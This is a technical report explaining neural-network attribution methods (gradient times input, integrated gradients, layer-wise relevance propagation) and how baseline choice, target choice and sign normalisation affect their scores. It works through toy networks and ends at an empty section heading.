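# Signed and target-agnostic attribution in neural networks: what each keeps and what each loses

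## What does an attribution measure, and what is its target?

Attribution methods explain what a neural network does on a particular input by scoring how much each part of the input, or of the network's interior, contributed to a result. For instance, if a network grades a photograph of a retina as diseased, an attribution method can produce a map with one score per pixel, and a doctor can check whether the high scores fall on the lesions. Researchers also call attribution scores relevance, importance or contribution scores, and Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) treat all of these terms as synonyms in *Robust Explainability*.

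Attribution methods differ in what they treat as the result to be explained. Many explain one output, such as the score for "severe disease", by giving positive numbers to the pixels that raised it and negative numbers to those that lowered it. Others don't single out an output and report only how strongly each part of the input mattered. Each approach discards information that the other keeps, as the arithmetic below shows.

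### From input to logits

A network that classifies things is a function. It takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, such as pixel intensities, and returns one number for each class, $S_1(x), \dots, S_C(x)$. These raw scores are the *logits*. They can take any value, so a final step, the *softmax*, turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

A language model works the same way, with one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

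Consider a toy network with two inputs, two classes and no hidden layers:

$$S_{cat} = 2x_1 - 3x_2 \qquad S_{dog} = -x_1 - 4x_2$$

On the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$, the cat logit is $2 - 6 = -4$ and the dog logit is $-1 - 8 = -9$. The softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 99.3%.

Each input's contribution to the cat logit is hard to dispute here. It is the weight times the input, which gives 2 for the first input and −6 for the second, and the two contributions sum to the logit. Anything that receives a score, like $x_1$, is a *source*. Sources can also be neurons or larger components inside the network. The *target* is the quantity whose value the scores account for, here the cat logit.

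A weight alone measures how much the output changes per unit of input, which differs from how much the input contributed to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the weights and choose the second investment. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the final capital is 115,000 dollars, of which the first contributed 105,000 and the second 10,000. The first investment therefore ranks higher by contribution, even though its weight is smaller. Ancona and colleagues call the weight a local attribution and the product of weight and input a global one, and they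 argue that an explanation usually calls for the global kind.

### Gradient times input, and integrated gradients

Deep networks are not linear, so no fixed weight connects a pixel to a logit. The nearest substitute is the gradient, meaning the rate at which the target changes when one input changes slightly. Multiplying it by the input gives the method *gradient times input*:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

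For the toy network, the derivative is just the weight, so the formula returns 2 and −6 as before. The method takes little compute because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Many networks use only one kind of nonlinearity, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In these networks, gradient times input gives the same scores as the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, an earlier method that distributes the output score backward through the network one layer at a time.

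Gradient times input can miss an input's effect where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ a score of zero, even though $x$ is the only input and setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

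Sudden jumps also cause problems. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe a single ReLU with a constant of −10 added to its input, so its output is zero until the input exceeds 10. Just past that point, the output is barely above zero, but the input's score jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10. The constant gets a score of −10, so the two scores sum to the output.

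*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with both problems by averaging the gradient along a route instead of reading it off at one point. The user picks a reference input $x'$, the *baseline*, and the method follows a straight line from there to the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

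For the flat function, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, which is how much the output rose. For real networks, a computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at separate points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points to come within 5% of the integral.

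### Completeness

That the scores came to exactly 1 is no accident. For integrated gradients the attributions always sum to the difference between the target's value on the input and its value on the baseline:

$$\sum_i R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

This property is called *completeness*. If the target is close to zero at the baseline, the scores add up to roughly the target's value. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) describes completeness as the requirement that the attributions together reflect both the sign and the size of the prediction. Completeness also makes percentages meaningful. For one molecule that a network classified as active against a protein, Sundararajan and colleagues could report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%.

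Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives half to each. Both answers add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective. Replacing the straight line with another path also preserves completeness, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes, although two interchangeable inputs may then receive different scores.

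Some researchers have tried to settle the matter by proving that only one method meets a list of reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. It offers other sets of requirements that only integrated gradients meets, but such a proof can persuade only those who accept the requirements, and not everyone accepts completeness. A reader commenting on Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that defends integrated gradients for studying the inside of networks, saw no need for the property. Someone replied, without claiming great confidence, that scores with no bound on their total hardly count as attributions. This seems to be a real disagreement about what "attribution" means, and more experiments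 would probably not resolve it.

### The baseline

A contribution is always a difference from a baseline input, so every signed score depends on the choice of baseline. The usual baseline is an all-black picture for images and zeros in place of the word embeddings for text. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the target is near zero at the baseline, but they add that the baseline should also carry no signal. A photograph of a microscope can be altered imperceptibly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero, but if that photograph were the baseline, traces of it would show up in the attributions.

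The choice of baseline, an input that carries no signal, depends on the subject. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores over many shuffles. A method that doesn't specify a baseline may still have one. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

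The choice of baseline can reverse an attribution's sign. In the toy network, $x_1 = 1$ contributes +2 to the cat logit when measured from zero, but $2 \times (1 - 3) = -4$ when measured from a baseline of $x_1 = 3$. The network and the input are the same in both cases, and the weight is positive.

Choosing a baseline is harder for a hidden layer, which has no obvious equivalent of the black image. One could use zero or the layer's average activation over a dataset. But feeding one layer's average into the next layer does not generally produce the next layer's average, so the attributions don't add up consistently from layer to layer. Apollo Research reported having no principled way to choose.

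### Choosing the target

After choosing the sources, baseline and formula, the user still has to choose the target, which is the number to explain. In Captum, a software library for attribution, the user sets the `target` parameter to pick one number from the model's output, such as a logit or a probability. The target can also be a summary of the whole output or a value inside the network. *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution*, a tutorial for Inseq, a library that works with text-generating models, includes entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options. Apollo Research attributes the value of a feature in one hidden layer to features in the layer before.

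Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to compute attributions for logits rather than probabilities, because probabilities saturate. In their example, the logit is the sum of two inputs, and a function converts it into a probability, which is 0.5 when both inputs are at their baseline of zero. If the first input is 50 and the second is 0, the probability is almost 1, and their method, DeepLIFT, assigns the whole increase of 0.5 to the first input. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still almost 1, but each input gets 0.25, so the first input's score halves even though its value has doubled. Scores for the logit itself don't have this defect.

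Using logits as targets also makes signs harder to interpret, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The toy network's logits of −4 and −9 give "cat" a probability of 99.3%, as would logits of 6 and 1. The sign of a single logit therefore doesn't show whether the network favours that class, and a source that lowers the cat logit can still make "cat" more likely. The second input does this by lowering the cat logit by 6 and the dog logit by 8.

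As one remedy, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting the source's average contribution to all the classes from each score. Another is to use a *logit difference* as the target, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. For "cat" minus "dog", the target's value is 5, of which the first input contributes 3 and the second 2, so both contributions are now positive. Shrikumar and colleagues used such differences in a test where they erased pixels to turn one handwritten digit into another. They ranked each pixel by its score for the original digit minus its score for the new one. The more recent *Hidden in Plain Sight* argues that single-class attributions highlight broad regions of an image that have no clear tie to the predicted class, and compares scores across several classes instead.

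### Two meanings of "target"

In machine learning, "target" also often means the correct answer. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) uses "target variable" this way. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) uses "attribution target" for the output being explained, and elsewhere uses "target" for the translated sentence.

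From here on, *target* means only the quantity to explain, and the correct answer is the *label*. The label comes with the data, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the label. Computing an attribution for the cat logit requires no label. In practice, though, people usually explain the output for the correct class, as Ancona and colleagues remark. The label then determines the target, and this can leak the label into the explanation.

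### Three kinds of score

A *raw signed attribution* is positive when the source raises the target's value relative to the baseline and negative when it lowers it. All the scores so far have been of this kind. On the retina photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores in their interiors, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. There is some evidence that negative scores reflect a real effect, since the target's value rose when Ancona and colleagues removed negatively scored pixels from an image of a handwritten digit. But on Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, the gradient-based methods they tested were poor at predicting the sign.

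*Target-sign normalisation* multiplies each raw score by the sign of the target's value:

$$\tilde R_i = \mathrm{sign}(S_c) \cdot R_i$$

A positive result then means the source is *facilitating*, or pushing the target further in the direction it went, whether up or down. A negative result means the source is *inhibiting*, or pushing against that direction. Papers that use this operation usually don't give it that name.

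A *target-agnostic attribution* doesn't require choosing an output. For example, one simple method treats a source's contributions to all the logits as a vector and takes its length, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The different scores in the toy network are as follows.

| Source | Raw signed, cat logit (−4) | Target-sign normalised, cat logit | Raw signed, cat minus dog (5) | Target-agnostic |
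|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | +2 | −2 | +3 | 2.2 |
| $x_2 = 2$ | −6 | +6 | +2 | 10 |

An attribution can have a target without having a sign. Saliency maps, one of the earliest attribution methods for images, take the absolute value of the gradient of one class score. That score is the target, but the absolute value removes the distinction between support for the class and opposition to it.

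Two published definitions distinguish attribution methods that depend on a target from those that don't. Sarti and colleagues call a method *target-dependent* if it computes its scores in relation to the value of the chosen target, so that different values give different scores. Jethani and colleagues call a method *class-dependent* if it computes its scores as a function of a class, so that the same input gets different scores for at least one pair of classes. Sarti and colleagues use "target-insensitive" for methods that ignore the output, such as reading off a language model's attention weights. This report uses *target-agnostic* for those methods and *target-insensitive* for methods that take a target but return nearly the same scores whichever target they get.

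Jethani and colleagues themselves point out that, under the class-based definition, a class-dependent method becomes class-independent if it always receives the class that the network predicts, because the input alone determines the prediction. The method still explains one chosen output, though, so it is not target-agnostic.

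## How does normalising by the target's sign work, and when does it mislead?

A raw signed attribution doesn't always show whether a source supported the target's value. If the target is negative, a source with a negative score supported that value by making it more negative.

Negative targets are common. Neurons that use the SiLU, a popular nonlinearity, can output negative numbers, unlike those that use a ReLU. For example, the SiLU turns an input of −2 into about −0.24. Models that predict quantities can also output negative values. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) interprets positive scores as raising the prediction and negative scores as lowering it, so if a model forecasts a temperature change of −3 degrees, the features behind the cooling have negative scores.

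It is easy to confuse support for a positive output with support for the classifier's decision. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, considers a linear classifier with a single output, which chooses class 1 if the output is positive and class 2 otherwise. Each feature's score is its weight times its value. A positive score is meant to show that the feature supports the decision, and a negative score that it contradicts it. If the classes are "urban" and "rest", buildings get positive scores and trees negative ones. These signs are correct for a photograph of a city. For a photograph of a forest, the output is negative and the trees still get negative scores, even though they are the reason for the decision. Multiplying every score by the sign of the output corrects this.

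### Two formulas

Let $a_i$ be the raw signed attribution of source $i$ and $t$ the target's value. There are two ways to normalise:

$$\tilde a_i = a_i \cdot \mathrm{sign}(t) \qquad\qquad \hat a_i = \frac{a_i}{t}$$

The operation in the previous section gives the *sign-normalised score* $\tilde a_i$. Dividing this score by the target's absolute value $|t|$ gives the *quotient* $\hat a_i$. In the toy network, where the cat logit is −4, the sign-normalised scores were −2 and 6, so the quotients are −0.5 and 1.5. If the raw scores add up to $t$, the sign-normalised scores add up to $|t|$ and the quotients add up to 1, so the quotients can be read as shares, here −50% and 150%.

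Multiplying a sign-normalised score by the sign of $t$ again recovers the original score. Recovering it from the quotient requires the value of $t$, because the quotient discards scale. The quotient also discards units, which matters when the target is a physical or monetary quantity. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that the explanation of a price should be in dollars, so that each score is the amount of money a feature accounts for. Sign-normalised scores keep the target's units.

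The quotient also becomes very large when the target is near zero. If two sources contribute 3 and −2.99, the target is 0.01 and the quotients are 300 and −299.

For a single input, both formulas give the same signs and the same ranking, because they differ only by the positive factor $|t|$. Software that draws heatmaps often divides all the scores by the largest absolute score, which makes the two maps identical. The choice of formula matters when someone compares scores across inputs or targets.

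Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, instead divide an initial map of contributions by the absolute value of its total. This removes the scale but keeps the raw signs.

Both formulas assume that the target's baseline value is zero. If that value is $t'$ instead, the target changes by $t - t'$, and the sign of that difference gives the direction of the change. A target that falls from 10 to 4 is still positive, but the sources that lowered it explain the change.

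### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the oldest attribution methods for deep networks, has the quotient built in. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP passes a quantity called "relevance" backward from the output, and the user can choose how much to start with.

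Suppose neuron $i$ has activation $x_i$ and connects to neuron $j$ in the next layer with weight $w_{ij}$. It contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, and all such contributions add up to $z_j$, the value of neuron $j$ before its nonlinearity. If neuron $j$ holds relevance $R_j$, the basic rule gives neuron $i$

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

The fraction $z_{ij}/z_j$ is the quotient from above with neuron $j$ as the target. It is positive if neuron $i$'s contribution $z_{ij}$ has the same sign as $z_j$ and negative if it has the opposite sign. Multiplying by $R_j$ then makes the sign relative to the output, so a source that opposes a neuron with negative relevance receives positive relevance from it.

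In a ReLU network without biases (the constants that a neuron adds to its inputs), this rule reduces to gradient times input. To see why, take $x_i$ out of the sum:

$$R_i = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{R_j}{z_j}$$

Now let $m_i = R_i / x_i$ be a neuron's relevance per unit of activation. An active ReLU neuron outputs exactly $z_j$, so for active neurons $R_j / z_j$ is $m_j$. An inactive neuron outputs zero, receives no relevance and drops out of the sum. That leaves

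$$m_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, m_j$$

The chain rule of calculus gives the same recursion for the gradient of $t$ with respect to each activation. The two calculations can therefore differ only in where they start. At the output, the gradient of $t$ with respect to itself is 1, while $m$ is the starting relevance $R_{out}$ divided by $t$. So at the input

$$R_i = \frac{R_{out}}{t} \cdot x_i \frac{\partial t}{\partial x_i}$$

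Starting from $R_{out} = t$ gives gradient times input. Starting from 1 gives the quotient, gradient times input divided by $t$. Starting from $|t|$ gives the sign-normalised score.

Hobson (2022) makes the same substitution of relevance per unit of activation in a series of forum posts, *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves that LRP and gradient times input are equivalent for piecewise linear activations. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the two as equivalent "within a scaling factor", which is $R_{out}/t$ in the formula above and can be negative.

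A small network shows the effect. It has inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3 \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2) = 1 \qquad t = -2h_1 + 4h_2 = -2$$

If we start from $t = -2$, the hidden neurons receive −6 and 4. The first input gets $\tfrac{1}{3}(-6) + 3(4) = 10$, and the second gets $\tfrac{2}{3}(-6) - 2(4) = -12$. These are the values of gradient times input, and they sum to −2. If we start from 1 instead, the hidden neurons receive 3 and −2, and the inputs get −5 and 6, so every sign flips and the sum is 1.

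Samek and colleagues start from the class's logit, while the sample code in *SIGNed XAI for Image and Time Series Models*, a PyPI page for an attribution package, starts from 1 at the predicted class. For a positive logit the maps differ only in scale, but for a negative one they have opposite colours, and a reader who doesn't know the starting value can't tell which convention applies. Nam and Lee object that LRP's scores keep their strength but reverse sign when a logit is negative, whether because the network made a mistake or because a user changed it.

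In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) define relevance as the quotient. They treat relevance like a probability that may be negative, with a total of 1 in every layer, so that scores from different layers are comparable. They say that normalising the output relevance affects only the absolute scale of the scores. This is true under their assumptions, which require the total output relevance to be positive. A single negative logit doesn't meet that requirement, and dividing by it would also flip the signs of the scores.

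The reduction to gradient times input also depends on the ReLU. The documentation of LXT, a library that applies LRP to language models, works through the SiLU in *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* There LRP still multiplies the input by a chain of derivatives, but it replaces the SiLU's gradient with the SiLU's output divided by its input. At an input of −2, that ratio is about 0.12 and the gradient is about −0.09, so the two methods disagree on the sign. The ratio is positive because it compares the input and output with zero, and both are below zero. The gradient is negative because it describes a small step from −2, where the SiLU has already passed its lowest point and lowering the input further would raise the output.

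### Small totals and biases

The basic rule divides by $z_j$ at every neuron, so the trouble with small targets can arise anywhere in the network. A common remedy, the *epsilon rule*, adds a small constant to the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

The sign in the denominator gives the constant the same sign as the total, so adding it moves the total away from zero. Without it, adding 1 to a total of −0.5 would give 0.5 and reverse every score that passes through the neuron. With it, each neuron passes on the fraction $|z_j| / (|z_j| + \varepsilon)$ of its relevance, and the rest disappears. If contributions of 3 and −2.99 meet at a neuron with relevance 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 reduces the scores from 300 and −299 to about 2.97 and −2.96, and the neuron passes on only 1% of its relevance.

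The constant need not be tiny. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applied LRP to classifiers of tissue images, used $\varepsilon = 1$ in the final classification layer. Samek and colleagues report that the epsilon rule drives the relevance of neurons with weak net contributions towards zero, which makes the maps sparser. They also show that the constant changes the baseline from which each activation is measured, from zero in the basic rule to a fraction of the activation's own value. For a neuron with $z_j = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, that fraction is one fifth.

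A bias adds to a neuron's value but does not come from any input, so a user of LRP has to decide whether $z_j$ includes it. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) includes the bias in $z_j$. The equivalence with gradient times input still holds, but the inputs' scores no longer add up to the starting relevance, because some of it goes to the biases. Leaving the bias out makes the scores add up again, but it can badly distort the individual scores.

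Hobson describes how the rule can mislead. Suppose a neuron's value is 5.03, of which 5 comes from the bias and 0.02 and 0.01 come from two inputs. The value is large because of the bias. But if the denominator is only the inputs' total of 0.03, the rule scales up their contributions until they account for the whole value, and the inputs receive about 3.35 and 1.68.

Scores can get the wrong sign in the same way. If the inputs contribute 1 and −2 and the bias contributes 6, the value is 5. The inputs alone sum to −1, so dividing by −1 and multiplying by 5 gives them scores of −5 and 10. The input that lowered the value now has a large positive score. Hobson's first solution treats each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so that the bias gets its own score. The other compares the network's values with those on a baseline input, which cancels the biases because they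 are the same in both cases.

### A negative logit can win

When a model has a single output and a decision threshold at zero, as in the city and forest example, the target's sign determines the decision. The logits of a softmax classifier have no such threshold, so a logit's sign does not determine the predicted class.

Suppose sources 1 and 2 contribute +3 and −4 to the logit of class A, which is therefore −1. The logit of class B is −5, all of it from a bias, so class A has a probability of about 0.98. Normalising by the sign of A's logit gives source 1 a score of −3 and source 2 a score of +4, so source 2 counts as facilitating.

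But source 2 lowers class A's probability. Removing its contribution would raise A's logit to 3 and its probability to 0.9997, while removing source 1's would lower them to −4 and 0.73. The normalised scores correctly show that source 2 pushed the logit of −1 below zero, but they misrepresent its effect on the classification, which is what most readers of a heatmap want to know about.

Whether a source counts as facilitating or inhibiting can also change when the network's predictions don't. Adding 10 to the biases of both logits raises the logits to 9 and 5. As in the toy network, this doesn't change the probabilities or the contributions of the two sources. But A's logit is now positive, so the normalised scores become +3 and −4, and source 2 changes from facilitating to inhibiting.

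A logit difference removes the fault. The difference A minus B is 4, the sum of +3 from source 1, −4 from source 2 and +5 from B's bias. Adding 10 to both logits leaves the difference at 4.

| Target | Value | Source 1, raw | Source 2, raw | Source 1, normalised | Source 2, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit A | −1 | +3 | −4 | −3 | +4 |
| Logit A, after adding 10 to both logits | 9 | +3 | −4 | +3 | −4 |
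| A minus B | 4 | +3 | −4 | +3 | −4 |
| B minus A | −4 | −3 | +4 | +3 | −4 |

Normalisation is useful in the last two rows. Reversing the order of subtraction flips the signs of the raw scores but leaves the normalised scores unchanged, because the sign of the difference shows which class won. "Facilitating" then means favouring the winner over the other class. Researchers studying circuits in language models use the same kind of difference.

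With more than two classes, the user must also say which alternative the winner is compared with. If a source adds 3 to A, 1 to B and 5 to C, it favours A over B but C over A, and a single sign cannot represent both effects.

### Adding a function to every logit

Adding a constant to all the logits changes only the sign-normalised scores. Adding a function of the input can change the raw scores as well. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can add any function $g(x)$ to every logit without changing the probabilities or the loss:

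$$\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x) \qquad\qquad \nabla \tilde S_c(x) = \nabla S_c(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

Since $g$ can be anything, the gradient of a single logit can be anything too. In the example, suppose $g$ subtracts twice source 1's contribution to A, or 6, from both logits. Source 1's raw score for logit A changes from +3 to −3, and its contribution to B becomes −6, but every prediction stays the same. Its contribution to A minus B is still $-3 - (-6) = +3$.

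Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", yet gradient maps of ordinary image classifiers tend to highlight sensible parts of the picture. To explain this, they suggest that a classifier's logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients look sensible when that model resembles the real data. They tested this by training classifiers with an extra term that brings the implicit model closer to the data. The gradient maps improved, and they got worse when the training pushed the model away from the data. With the extra term, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 78.0% to 72.2%.

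If Srinivas and Fleuret are right, a neat heatmap of one logit is weak evidence about how the network tells one class from another. Attributions are also commonly checked by deleting pixels and watching the logit. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend watching the probability or the accuracy instead, since a change in one logit may reflect only how typical the altered image is of its class. They list Ancona and colleagues among those who tracked logits. When Ancona and colleagues removed negatively scored pixels, the logit rose, which confirmed the signs for that logit but did not show that the class became more probable.

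### Regression needs a reference value

A model that predicts a quantity has no softmax, so adding 10 to its output makes the prediction wrong. However, zero can still be an arbitrary point on the scale. Suppose a model forecasts −3 °C, and a north wind contributes −8 degrees. Normalising by the sign of the forecast labels the wind as facilitating, because both numbers are negative. In kelvin, the same forecast is about 270, so the wind's contribution of −8 has the opposite sign and is labelled as inhibiting.

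What the user needs is a value to compare the prediction with. Letzgus and colleagues argue that this reference value $\tilde y$ should be part of the question, as in "why is this item valued at 1,200 dollars and not its usual 1,000?" The function to explain is then

$$g(x) = f(x) - \tilde y$$

Target-sign normalisation should therefore take the sign from $g$, not $f$. If the usual temperature is 5 °C, the forecast is 8 degrees below it in either unit, and the wind is facilitating in both. If a house is valued at 900 dollars per square metre where 1,000 is usual, the facilitating features are those that lowered the price, even though the price is positive.

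The reference value can change how credit is divided as well as its sign. Letzgus and colleagues describe an auction in which one bidder offers 1,100 and another 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. Measured from zero, each bidder receives roughly half the credit (the Shapley values are 650 and 450), since either alone would have brought in a substantial sum. If the seller would not have sold for less than 1,000, only the extra 100 needs explaining, and all the credit for it goes to the first bidder.

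Subtracting the reference value from the output is not enough to get this answer from LRP, because it changes only the bias of the last layer. LRP treats biases as unexplained, so the inputs' scores stay essentially the same. Applying the sign of $g$ afterwards can flip all the scores at once but can't redistribute credit between the bidders.

Letzgus and colleagues propose either training a second network to reproduce $g$ over the relevant range of values, or rewriting the last layers so that they compute $g$ exactly, with the reference value spread over the hidden neurons. In the auction, the higher bid equals half the sum of the bids plus half the gap between them, which is $1{,}000 + 100$. The neuron for the sum accounts for almost all of the price. The rewriting subtracts the same amount from each large activation and uses what is left as the reference point, with the amount set so that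 the output there is 1,000. This reduces the contribution of the sum from 1,000 to 50 and that of the gap from 100 to 50, so the difference between the bidders makes up a much larger share of the explanation.

For methods that need a baseline input, such as integrated gradients, an input where $f$ is zero is generally not one where $g$ is zero, and there may be many candidates for a new baseline. Letzgus and colleagues suggest replacing $g$ with $\max(0, g)$, which is also zero at the old baseline. For a positive prediction, this works only if the reference value lies between zero and the prediction. It therefore can't handle the house that costs less than usual, where $f$ and $g$ have different signs.

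### When the target crosses zero

The sign function jumps at zero, even when the zero is well chosen. If two sources contribute 3.00 and −2.99, the target is 0.01. If a slight change to the input turns the second contribution into −3.01, the target becomes −0.01. The raw scores barely change, but the sign-normalised scores go from 3.00 and −2.99 to −3.00 and 3.01, and the quotients go from 300 and −299 to −300 and 301. The epsilon rule bounds the quotients but does not remove the jump, because its denominator changes sign at the same point. When the target is exactly zero, the sign function returns zero, so both normalised scores become zero.

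Whether the jump is a defect depends on the target. When the target is the difference between two logits, crossing zero means that the other class now has the higher logit, so sources that favoured the first class should change from facilitating to inhibiting. In hidden layers, crossing zero often makes little difference. A neuron that moves from 0.01 to −0.01 has almost the same effect on the next layer, yet the label of every source reverses.

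A simple safeguard is to compare the target's size with the sum of the absolute contributions. Here the target's size is 0.01 and the sum is about 6, so the target's sign depends on a tiny difference between the positive and negative contributions. Raw scores are then more informative, as are LRP variants that propagate positive and negative contributions separately. The jump in normalised scores when the target changes sign also affects averages over many inputs, since a source with a steady raw contribution can be facilitating on half of them and inhibiting on the rest.

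Normalising helps when a system has a mirror symmetry. The Lorenz-63 equations, a simple model of convection that *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses as a test case, have three variables. Reversing the signs of the first two gives another state that evolves as a mirror image of the original. If a model predicts the first variable and respects this symmetry, the gradient-times-input scores for a state and its mirror image have opposite signs. The prediction also changes sign, so the sign-normalised scores are the same for both states, as they should be if the same mechanism is at work.

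### The sign of the input

*SIGNed explanations* (Gumpfer, Prim and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similarly named method, SIGN, which uses the input's sign rather than the target's. One version, gradient × SIGN, multiplies the gradient by the input's sign instead of its value. Another applies SIGN in the input layer of LRP.

Gradient × SIGN is meant to remove a bias that comes from multiplying the gradient by the input. Suppose the gradient is 5 at two pixels whose values are 0.1 and −2. Gradient times input gives them 0.5 and −10, so the second pixel looks twenty times as important only because its value is further from zero. A heatmap of these scores therefore shows the image's contrasts as if they were evidence. Gradient × SIGN gives the pixels 5 and −5, so they look equally important.

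SIGN loses completeness, because its scores no longer add up to the target's value. It also doesn't resolve how to interpret scores for a negative target. A positive score still means that the source raises the target, and whether that counts as support depends on the target's sign.

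## How can support and opposition be kept from cancelling?

A source has a signed score of zero if it doesn't affect the target, or if it raises the target along one path through the network and lowers it by the same amount along another. Target-sign normalisation can't separate these cases, because multiplying zero by a sign still gives zero.

*CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that estimates a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature usually lowers the estimate, but it lowers it much less if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. If the two effects cancel and both inputs get a score of zero, a doctor would wrongly conclude that the model didn't use either input.

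### The XNOR network

XNOR is a function of two binary inputs that returns 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. Dejl and colleagues use a small network that computes it:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) \qquad y = 1 - h_1 - h_2$$

On the input (1, 1), the two inputs cancel at both hidden neurons, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ are zero and the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias. The output is also 1 at the baseline, (0, 0).

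The standard methods give both inputs a score of zero. Gradient times input is zero because neither hidden neuron is active. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the inputs are equal and the hidden neurons stay at zero. LRP assigns all the relevance to the bias. The Shapley value is also zero, because switching $x_1$ on first lowers the output from 1 to 0, switching it on second raises it from 0 to 1, and the average of −1 and +1 is zero.

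These zero scores satisfy completeness, since the output is the same at the input and the baseline. But both inputs matter, because changing either one to 0 would change the output to 0. Dejl and colleagues' method, CAFE, gives each input two scores, +1 and −1, and the bias a score of +1. Each input's two scores match the two cases that the Shapley value averages.

The 2025 revision of *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines such conflicts. One set of features counteracts another if the second set alone moves the target in one direction and adding the first set then moves it in the opposite direction. The size of the counteraction is the smaller of the two changes. In the XNOR network, $x_1$ alone lowers the output by 1 and adding $x_2$ raises it by 1, so the two inputs have a conflict of size 1.

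One feature can counteract another without being counteracted in return. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 0.9 if only $x_1$ is on. Adding $x_2$ reduces the output to zero, so $x_2$ counteracts $x_1$. But the output is also zero when only $x_2$ is on, so $x_1$ has nothing to counteract. Dejl and colleagues count two features as in conflict if either counteracts the other.

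To estimate how common conflicts are, they counted inactive neurons with non-zero inputs in models trained on tables of data. On average, these made up 49% of the neurons in multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of fully connected layers) and 30% of those in FT-Transformers (transformers designed for tables). This may overestimate conflicts, because a neuron can also be inactive when all its inputs push it down, which isn't a conflict.

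### Separate shares inside each neuron

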